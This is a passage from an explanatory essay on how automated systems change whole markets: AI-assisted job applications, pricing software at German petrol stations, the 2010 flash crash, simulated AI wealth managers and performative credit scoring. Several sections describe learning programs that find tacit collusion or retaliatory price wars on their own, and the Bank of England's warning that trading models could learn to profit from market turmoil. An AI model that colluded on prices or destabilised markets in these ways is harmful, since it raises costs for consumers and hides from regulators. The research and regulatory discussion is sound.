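Cowgill and colleagues then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and evaluators guessed their expertise. On average, AI helped novices slightly more than experts, and evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. But among people from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts more, and evaluators became more accurate, perhaps because poor English had hidden the experts' knowledge. More than 80% of the job seekers in van Inwegen's trial lived in countries where English is not the native language, so something similar may have happened there, but the trial's estimates were too imprecise to show whether these job seekers gained more than the others.

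In the podcast interview, Cowgill adds that many tests have a maximum score that too many people can get close to, so AI mostly helps the people further below it. A harder task, such as a long data analysis, gives able people more room to show what they can do with AI.

Harder tasks are more expensive to set and judge. In the experiments, evaluators' demand for expensive information such as background checks rose 6% to 9% when candidates could use AI. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job. An employer that gets 60 applications within a few minutes can't do this with every applicant, so it still needs a cheaper way to make a shortlist.

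### Which findings needed a whole market

| Finding | Could a trial that randomises individual applicants show it? |
|---|---|
| Writing help gets the person who uses it more work (van Inwegen and colleagues) | Yes |
| An AI tool gets its users more callbacks (Cui and colleagues) | Yes, but the result includes rivals' losses |
| AI-assisted letters don't win more interviews (Abbas Nejad and colleagues) | Yes |
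| Evaluators judge applicants less accurately when AI is available (Cowgill and colleagues) | Yes, if evaluators know that applicants can use it |
| Employers give less weight to tailored letters (Galdin and Silbert; Cui and colleagues) | No |
| Employers rely more on reviews (Cui and colleagues) | No |
| Able workers lose jobs to less able ones (Galdin and Silbert) | No, and the evidence so far is a simulation |

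Cowgill's experiments show that a small study can reproduce part of what happens when everyone uses AI. Cui and colleagues point out that evaluators in these experiments knew whether applicants had used AI, so they could adjust at once. In a real market, employers have to work out for themselves that letters have changed, and applicants respond by sending more letters.

A platform could get closer to the full-scale effect by randomising employers, so that every applicant to some employers had the tool and no applicant to the others did. The experiment would need to run long enough for each group of employers to learn how much weight to give a letter. In van Inwegen's trial, the same employers could get applications from people with and without the tool, so they had little reason to read the two kinds differently.

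Even this design would miss some effects. Freelancers apply to many employers, so those who save time applying to one group could use it to apply to the other. The platform could withhold its own tool from the comparison group, but applicants have been able to paste any job description into ChatGPT since November 2022, so those employers would also get letters written with AI.

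## Petrol pricing software in Germany: margins that depend on what rivals adopt

Pricing software can become more valuable to sellers as more of them use it, whereas a tool that writes job applications loses its value as more applicants use it. The software may earn a seller nothing extra until competitors have it too, and then customers pay more. The best field evidence for this comes from German petrol stations.

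Two stations on the same road would both earn more if they kept prices high, but each can win customers by being slightly cheaper. A cartel avoids this with an illegal agreement. Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the other to match a cut, which economists call tacit collusion. According to *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), tacit collusion did not break competition law when pricing programs learned it by themselves.

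Since 2013, every German station has had to report each price change to a federal office within a minute, and websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers. The government wanted to help drivers find the cheapest pump, but the rule also gives each station's software its rivals' prices almost at once. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. It uses a station's own prices, sales and costs, its rivals' prices, and conditions such as the weather to set a price that serves a goal such as profit. One supplier says that 80% to 90% of owners leave its default settings alone.

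### Working out which stations had the software

Nobody published a list of the stations that bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which ones had it from minute-by-minute prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. They examined how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers.

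For each habit, the researchers looked for the week when it changed most sharply at each station. One sudden change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two habits changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

"Adopter" therefore means a station that abruptly began to price as software would. Some errors are likely. For example, a station that bought the software before 2016 would look like a non-adopter. One supplier also told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its product was sold there.

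Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise software or train staff, and conditions at any one station are unlikely to affect that decision.

### What happened to margins

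Adopting pricing software raised German petrol stations' margins (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost of fuel) by about 15% on average, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not change when only some of them adopted the software. When all of them did, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

The size of the increase changed between versions of the paper.

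| Version | Average rise for adopters | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| January 2021 working paper | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Published version (2024) | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The 28% comes from a working paper listed under Assad, and the 38% from one that Assad, Clark and colleagues circulated in January 2021. The working papers used three pricing habits to identify adopters, and the 2021 version classed about 30% of stations as adopters. The researchers later dropped one habit, the average size of a price change, and added responses to oil prices and weather. In every version, margins did not change when one of two stations adopted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes the 28%.

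If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, local monopolists, meaning stations with no competitor in their postcode, should gain from it too. In the 2021 version, monopolists who adopted saw no significant change in average prices or margins, and their highest prices fell a little. This also counts against the idea that adopting brands raised their prices for some unrelated reason, since prices should then have risen at their monopoly stations too.

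The 2021 working paper found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Most adoption dates from mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins, too short a period to tell whether the increase lasted.

Once both stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match its rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

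### Why a price cut stops paying

Suppose two stations sell 2,000 litres a day between them, and each can choose a price that leaves a margin of 10 cents a litre or one that leaves 8. At equal prices they split the sales. If one is cheaper, it sells 1,400 litres and the other sells 600. A station's daily profit is then:

| | Rival's margin is 10 cents | Rival's margin is 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Own margin is 10 cents | €100 | €60 |
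| Own margin is 8 cents | €112 | €80 |

The lower price earns more that day whatever the rival does, so two owners who think only one day ahead will both choose it and earn €80 each.

Now let a learning program set the price at each station. After each combination of yesterday's prices, it estimates what each price would earn today and on the days that follow. It usually picks the price with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other one to improve its estimates. Two such programs can settle into this pattern:

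- If both prices were high yesterday, charge the high price.
- If one station was cheaper yesterday, charge the low price.
- If both prices were low yesterday, go back to the high price.

When one program cuts its price, its station earns €112 that day. The next day both prices are low and the station earns €80, for a total of €192 over two days instead of €200. The program then lowers its estimate of what a cut earns and goes back to the high price. The same thing happens at the other station. The programs have exchanged no messages, and neither owner has asked for high prices.

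If the other station's manager checks the rival's price once a week, a price cut by the program earns €112 a day for a week, or €84 more than leaving the price alone. The program will keep cutting, and the manager will eventually have to follow. This would explain why margins did not change when only one station in a two-station market adopted the software.

### Simulated sellers

The idea that programs could learn this came from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs compete for simulated customers. The programs used Q-learning, a method that updates estimates much like those in the example. In the basic version, each program could react only to the previous round's prices.

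Across 1,000 simulations with two sellers, the programs earned about 80% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over ordinary competition. In the petrol example, each station earns €80 under competition and €100 at the monopoly price, so gaining 80% of the difference would bring its profit to €96.

High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. In that case, a better program could undercut them and take most of their customers, and prices would soon fall. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the strategies the programs had learned. A price cut set off a temporary price war, after which prices gradually returned to their high level, so undercutting was unprofitable. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the simulation in another programming language and found profit gains of 70% to 90% and the same price wars.

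### Doubts about the simulations

Q-learning programs can need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day by early 2026. At 20 changes a day, 100,000 rounds would take nearly 14 years, yet margins began to rise after about one year. This may be partly because suppliers train their software on past data before it sets any prices. The commercial programs may also learn faster than Q-learning does, but the suppliers keep the details secret.

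One supplier's published method seems closer to passive learning, in which a program adapts to rivals' past behavior without trying out prices to see how rivals react. The economists Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990 that passive learners can't reach collusive prices if they simply choose the best price for the moment. Assad and colleagues reply that such a program might still reach collusive prices if it plans a sequence of prices, because visible prices and fast reactions make undercutting easy to detect and punish. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the simulations may not describe what happened at German pumps.

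The simulated markets are also simple. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that the evidence on pricing algorithms comes almost entirely from markets where every seller uses the same one, and mostly from markets with two sellers. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. Calvano and colleagues varied the number of sellers, their costs and the level of uncertainty, and the programs still learned to charge high prices. The German study also partly answers this objection, because real stations face changing demand and costs, but its clearest results come from markets with two or three stations.

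Other researchers have shown that programs that explore too little can get stuck at high prices by accident. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) examines how adaptive pricing can produce outcomes that only look collusive. The distinction between accident and collusion affects how long high prices will last, though it matters less to drivers. A better program would correct a mistake but could keep a strategy that works. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can come close to the monopoly level even when no strategy contains an explicit threat, and suggests widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover this.

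### Language models and landlords

A language model that sets prices starts with general knowledge of markets, so it could need less time to learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* studies markets where sellers use different language models. The main court cases on pricing software concern competitors who use the same supplier. The US Department of Justice and several states allege that RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, used landlords' private data on rents and discounts to recommend higher rents to all of them. A court refused to dismiss the case in autumn 2026 (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). In separate litigation, a federal court approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

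### What one firm's test would show

Suppose a petrol brand has one station in each of 500 two-station markets and tries the software in all of them. Its rivals don't have it, so the adoption share s in each market is one half. If the German results hold, margins will not move. The brand will conclude that the software doesn't raise profits, and a regulator who sees the same data will conclude that it doesn't hurt drivers. Neither will learn that margins would rise by almost 40% if the rivals bought it too. Even if the rivals did buy it, the test would have to run for more than a year to show the increase.

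Within one market, the software has no effect on margins until every station adopts it. Across a country, the average effect rises gradually with adoption. If a share s of all stations in two-station markets adopts at random, and margins rise by 40% only where both stations have the software, the average margin rises by 40% × s², because both stations have it in s² of the markets. An adopter's rival has the software with probability s, so a trial that compares adopters with non-adopters finds a gap of 40% × s.

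| Share of stations adopting | Markets where both have it | Gap between adopters and non-adopters | Average rise in margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | 36% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | – | 40% |

When 1% of stations have adopted the pricing software, the gap in margins is too small to notice among ordinary differences between stations. In markets with three stations, if each adopts independently, the share of markets where all three have the software is s³, where s is the share of stations that have adopted. That is under 1% even when a fifth of stations have adopted.

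Other markets may have no such threshold. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* studies online retailers that update prices at different speeds. In its model, all firms' prices can rise when only one firm adopts better pricing technology, because slower rivals know that the fast firm will respond to whatever they charge. A single firm's test might then reveal the effect, if someone also recorded its rivals' prices.

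### What a regulator could measure

Petrol markets are local, so a regulator could in principle run a saturation design like the one in the French job placement study. The regulator would allow the software at every station in some towns, at one station in others and at none in the rest, then compare margins after about two years. Companies would probably object to being told which of their stations may use it.

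Clark and Ershov propose starting with a census of pricing software. The German data don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program, and the remedy may depend on this. If the stations share a supplier, the regulator can look at what data the supplier pools. If they don't, the only thing to investigate may be how the programs react to one another. A census would also let a regulator repeat the comparison of markets where none, some or all of the stations had adopted the software, without guessing which ones had.

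It could also test programs before release. Clark and Ershov suggest running them through simulated scenarios and flagging any that punish a rival's price cut to keep prices high. A useful test would let each program compete for a long time against copies of itself and other popular programs, because a program can't learn about retaliation from a rival whose price is fixed. Clark and Ershov add that a program's pricing rules, unlike those of human colluders, are written in its code. That is less helpful when the program is a neural network, because its rule is spread over thousands of numbers set by training.

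*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, quotes the argument that people who design collusive programs would probably leave a trail of evidence, as cartels do in their emails. That evidence should help against deliberate schemes, but it would not exist if nobody intended the programs to collude.

Regulators can also change market rules and observe the effects. In simulations that Assad, Calvano and colleagues describe, an online marketplace could make collusion harder by giving more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. On 1 April 2026, Germany limited petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Jung and colleagues compared the 28 days before and after, and found that petrol margins had risen by 5 to 6 cents a litre, although the effect faded over time. Diesel margins did not change significantly. The rule took effect during an energy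 crisis and covered every station in the country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected German stations for comparison, and some of the rise may have had other causes.

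## The 2010 flash crash: trading programs reacting to one another

Margins at German petrol stations began to rise about a year after neighbouring stations had all adopted pricing software. Trading programs can react to one another much faster, within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour.

Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash. The CFTC oversees futures and the SEC oversees shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* came out in stages, with the main findings on 30 September 2010. These centre on the E-Mini, a futures contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading the shares.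 One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

### Half an hour on 6 May

Markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

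The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell thousands of contracts a day and avoid holding many at once. They soon began to resell. The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. In 14 seconds just before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who buy the futures when they are cheaper than the shares and sell the shares at the same time. Their trades spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-Minis, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

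At that moment the exchange's safety system stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. But many individual shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were roughly back where they had been.

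### How volume fed on itself

The crash involved a positive feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. The selling program sold more when trading was heavy, on the assumption that a busy market could absorb more sales. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, which allowed the program to sell another 2,430 (9% of that volume), about 12 times the 200 contracts that those traders had taken off the market.

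A toy model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Suppose other investors trade 6,000 contracts a minute, close to the average on the three days before the crash. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. If V is the volume in a minute, then

V(this minute) = 6,000 + 0.09 × m × V(previous minute)

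The loop gain is 0.09 × m, the extra volume that each contract traded in one minute produces in the next.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Loop gain | Program's sales in minute 1 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 540 | 593 | 593 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 540 | 964 | 981 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 540 | 2,211 | 3,517 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 540 | 5,375 | 29,479 |

If the gain g is below 1, sales level off at 1/(1 − g) times their starting rate, so a gain of 0.9 multiplies them by ten. If g is above 1, which here means more than about 11 changes of hands, sales grow until something else stops them. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation of automated wealth managers, uses the same formula for price falls that trigger further selling.

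At the average pace of the previous three days, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes and finished in about 20 minutes. The toy model with m = 10 gives about 34,000 sales in 13 minutes, but the match shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Trading was unusually heavy that day before the program started, so the loop can't account for all the extra volume.

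### What a test of the program would have shown

If the fund company had first tried the program on an order of 75 contracts, the sale would have taken about eight seconds at ordinary volume. The program set its speed from the previous minute's volume, so it would have finished before its own sales could affect that speed. High-frequency traders could also have held 75 contracts without needing to resell them.

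The usual alternative is a back-test, which runs a program against records of past trading. In a back-test of the full order, the program sells 9% of the recorded volume, but that volume doesn't respond to its sales, so the loop gain is zero by construction. The test would have predicted a smooth sale lasting a couple of hours.

A full-size trial might not have revealed the problem either. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts, which took more than five hours because people and several programs considered price and time as well as volume. The trouble therefore required a large order combined with a rule tied only to volume and a market where fast traders had no room to take on more contracts and other buyers were scarce.

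A simulation that included the other traders could in principle have shown the loop, but its designers would have needed to know how much the fast traders were willing to hold. Firms keep that secret, and researchers could measure it afterwards only because the regulator had records of every account. Even without foreseeing the loop, a careful reader of the rule might have asked what would happen if the price fell sharply, and a price limit would have been a simple precaution.

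### Was the program to blame?

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-Mini market, defended the order, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million and less than 9% of trading while the program ran. It also said that market sentiment had turned before the order began.

The last point is fair, but the 9% figure follows almost directly from the program's rule and would be much the same in a calm market or a crash. Total volume is also the wrong comparison if much of it came from traders passing the same contracts around. It would be better to compare the program's sales with the gap between how much investors were selling to reduce their holdings and how much others were buying to keep.

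Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, measured the gap between long-term selling and buying from records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the program sold about 35,000. If everything else had stayed the same, removing the program would have closed the gap.

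After the five-second pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, and prices rose. The earlier selling had pushed prices down because buyers were missing, and when they returned, the market was able to absorb even faster selling.

Kirilenko and colleagues used the same records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour, and labelled 16 of the most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days. The study also identified slower traders who bought and resold during the day, which it calls market makers, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000. The second-by-second relationship between the 16 accounts' purchases and price changes was about the same during the crash as on the days before, but the market makers' pattern changed.

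The fast programs behaved on 6 May roughly as they had on 3 May. Someone who tested one of them on an ordinary day would have seen the behaviour that later fed the crash and had no reason to object to it. But the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the study could have missed a modest change in their behaviour. High-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices dropped further. The regulators' report drew partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent accounts.

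Later work put more weight on how the markets were connected. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that the link between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together, which lets buyers in one market support the other. The data firm Nanex had argued that the selling program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which would make it harder to blame for pushing prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the program's orders instead sold immediately to whoever was bidding.

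In 2015 US prosecutors accused another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They said he had been spoofing, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel, so that other traders would believe many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His plea established that he misled the market, but not how much of the fall he caused. Spoofing works best on programs that adjust their prices to visible orders, so if he did contribute, he did so through other traders' reactions.

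Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". That still seems right, though the accounts differ on which reactions mattered most.

### Traders that learn to hold back

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. Programs that learn their own rules pose a different problem, similar to the one in the simulated pricing markets of the last section.

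Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with several traders who know an asset's true value. Other participants trade at random or ignore news, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total orders. If the informed traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which pushes the price towards the true value and reduces their profit. They would earn more together if they all traded less. Dou and colleagues gave each informed trader a Q-learning program, the kind that learned to keep prices high in the simulations of rival sellers.

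The programs learned to hold back in two ways. One arose when there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, so the programs could tell from the price whether anyone had traded heavily in the last round. They learned to trade cautiously after a calm price and heavily after a sharp move, so a program that stopped holding back triggered a period of competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

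When random trading was heavy, prices were too noisy for that, but the programs still ended up cautious because of a fault in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose heavy trading earns either +25 or −15 with equal chance, an average of 5, while cautious trading always earns 4. A program starts with the correct estimate of 5 for heavy trading and moves it halfway towards each new result. If the first round is bad, the estimate falls to −5 and the program switches to caution. If the first round is good, the estimate rises to 15 and the program keeps trading heavily, but a bad round next would bring the estimate down to 0 and make it switch too. The program corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps trading heavily and seeing the results. Once an estimate is low enough to make it switch, it can correct the error only when it tries heavy trading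 at random, which happens less and less often.

The more the programs held back, the less information the price carried about the asset and the harder it became to trade without moving the price. Holding back was easier when there were fewer informed traders. As with the petrol software, a firm would learn little about this by testing one program among human traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was none. This is a reasonable complaint about a word with legal weight, though Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. A stronger reservation is that all the evidence comes from simulations, which use a learning method far simpler than anything a large trading firm is likely to use.

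In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading models might learn that they earn more when markets are in trouble, and act in ways that make trouble more likely. Nobody has shown this in a real market.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Regulators also worry about herding, in which traders copy one another and drive prices away from their true value, but there is some evidence that language models are less prone to it than people. Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, gave language models a trading game that earlier researchers had given to people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). Each player gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what others have done. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than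 the people had, although they followed it when told to maximise profit and the crowd was worth following.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a whole market and found that prices tracked an asset's true value more closely as language models made up more of the traders, for all three models tested. But the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, which is a weak baseline. The paper attributes the improvement to agents that share accurate information, so their agreement could do harm if the information were wrong.

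Both results concern judgement, but much of the selling in a crash comes from rules for limiting losses, which involve little judgement. Traders who ignore one another can also sell at the same moment if they respond the same way to the same event. In October 1987, investors managed $60 to $90 billion of shares using portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that called for selling as prices fell.

### Automated wealth managers

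Kohli used a simulation to study what would happen if millions of ordinary investors had an AI agent managing their savings. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of 20 large US shares, adjusts the portfolio and checks its risk every day. Half the agents have a volatility target. When prices swing more than the target allows, they cut their holdings in proportion, so at twice the permitted volatility they hold half as much. Three in ten agents halve their holdings once a client has lost 15%. Clients also talk to their agents more after big market moves, which prompts more trading. The agents' orders move prices, and the simulation resamples the underlying returns from 33 years of real data.

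The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Share of the market that agents manage | Fall caused by agents in the worst 1% of five-day periods |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

The loss grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share, because in the model a sale four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. A straight-line forecast from the 1% stage would therefore overstate the damage at 15%. Noticing the loss is the harder problem, because an ordinary five-day move in this simulated market is nearly 3%, and a fall of 0.62% that happens a few days a year would not stand out. Yearly volatility rises only from 19.5% without the agents to 19.7% when they manage 15% of the market.

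Kohli also replayed real crises with the agents' sales moving prices, which a plain back-test does not allow. When agents managed 10% of the market, the 2020 crash, a fall of nearly 40%, became about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008 the final low was no deeper, because agents sold early in a long decline and had begun to buy back before the bottom. The danger seems to lie mainly in fast crashes.

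A company testing such an agent on a few thousand clients would find little wrong. Cutting risk when markets become volatile is sensible for each client, but it hurts everyone when a large fraction of investors do it on the same day. Giving agents different thresholds reduced the worst losses in the simulation by about half. Combining this with slower selling and a cap on agents' daily trading reduced them by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Market-wide selling was almost the same whether agents ran on the same model or on different ones, because their judgments mostly moved money from one share to another.

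This mechanism is less explosive than the one in 2010. The loop gain reached only 0.06 even when Kohli assumed that every agent had a risk rule and that large sales moved prices in full proportion to their size. Most of the damage came from agents reacting to the same signal at once, and relatively little from agents reacting to one another.

I would trust the model's comparison between remedies more than the size of its simulated losses. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The model also leaves out traders who notice the agents selling. Such traders could step in to buy, as buyers did within minutes on 6 May 2010, though Kohli notes that they could also make things worse by selling ahead of the agents.

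### What a circuit breaker can do

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or slows trading when prices move too far. The one that halted the E-Mini is based on stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. If triggering the waiting orders would push the price more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the exchange pauses trading for a few seconds. Traders can place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction. The pause keeps falling prices from triggering more sales and gives buyers a moment to notice that the price is low.

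The pause worked even though no one knew what had caused the fall. It left the original selling program running and did nothing for the individual shares still collapsing on other exchanges. The market-wide circuit breaker never tripped, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9% that day.

Chilton called for more breakers and other "time-outs", and regulators added them. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again if it falls 13%, and they close for the day if it falls 20%. Separate limits keep individual stocks from trading far outside their recent price range.

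A circuit breaker can limit a feedback loop, but it can't be used to predict one. In the toy model, a gain of 0.9 produces sales of 1,026 contracts in the second minute, and a gain of 1.35 produces 1,269. Nobody watching a busy market could tell those apart, but only the first loop levels off. The breaker works the same way in both cases, and it also stops justified price falls.

A circuit breaker can itself become part of a feedback loop. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. On its fourth day, investors rushed to sell before prices reached the second threshold, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

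Kohli tested a volume-based circuit breaker, which caps the agents' trading once their combined orders pass a threshold. The tightest version cut the worst losses by 59% but was active on 54% of days, so it worked mainly by restricting ordinary trading. When agents also sold more slowly and had varied thresholds, a looser cap was needed on only 0.7% of days.

Kohli also proposes a warning index, calculated from the agents' total orders, the market's volatility and an estimate of how far sales move prices. Across 240 simulated economies, the index from the first half of each run explained 56% of the variation in the worst losses of the second half, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market. To calculate the index, a regulator would need the combined orders of every firm that runs such agents, which no single firm can see. The index would also have to be recalibrated on real trading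 by AI agents, which doesn't yet exist at scale.

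## Credit scoring: predictions that change what they predict

A credit score can change the borrowers it describes, though over months or years rather than the seconds it took the trading programs of 2010 to change the prices they were reacting to. Suppose a lender finds in its records that people with several open credit accounts tend to repay, and starts giving them better scores. Applicants hear about this and open extra accounts before they apply. The extra accounts don't make anyone better at repaying, so the pattern fades as people learn about it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on this kind of adaptation, which computer scientists call strategic classification.

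The lender's reaction to a score can also change the outcome. If an applicant's score indicates high risk, the lender charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2021, first released in 2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues suggest that a lender could deal with the interest effect by predicting default at a given interest rate. They think applicants' adaptation is harder to fix.

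### Public forecasts that come true

The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money.

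In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, with no sudden jumps, its graph must meet the line on which the outcome equals the forecast. A forecaster who publishes the value at that point will be right.

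For example, a candidate might win 54% of the vote without a published forecast, but lose a quarter of a point for every point by which a forecast exceeds 50%, because supporters stay at home. A forecast of 54% then leads to a result of 53%, while a forecast of 53.2% leads to a result of 53.2%. The proof shows that a forecast matching the result exists, but the forecaster has to know how voters react in order to calculate it.

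In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the models that governments used to compare policies. Economists had estimated these models from people's behaviour under past policies, and people may behave differently once the policy changes. In Heckman and colleagues' simulation of college tuition, students who foresaw lower graduate pay changed their behaviour in this way. A lender has the same problem because its records describe people who had not yet encountered the new score.

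### A population that depends on the model

Machine learning usually assumes that the population stays the same whichever model a company uses. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which score each applicant gets. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population of applicants and outcomes that the lender sees once it uses the model θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts one case z, which consists of a person's features and what the person went on to do. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the population that it creates:

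PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

There are then two ways for a model to be good.

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the population that this model creates. A lender that retrains it on the new data gets the same model back.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, when we judge every model on the population that it creates itself.

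In practice, companies notice that a model's predictions have got worse and retrain it on recent data. Each new model is the best for the population the previous model created, and the process ends only if it reaches a stable model. The same process occurs when fraudsters adapt to a fraud detector, or when a company trains a chatbot on text written by earlier chatbots.

### A lender with two groups of borrowers

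Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin, but the example also works with a simple lender. Half the borrowers are in group A and half in group B. Without a score, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would fall behind on their payments, so each group is 20 points from 50% (μ = 0.2). The model predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of group A and 0.5 − θ of group B will fall behind. The lender sets interest rates to match these predictions, which changes the true shares to 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ. With ε = 0.2, each point that the model adds to group A's predicted rate raises the true rate by a fifth of a point.

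| Model | θ | Predicted rate for group A | True rate for group A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before the score | 0.2 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
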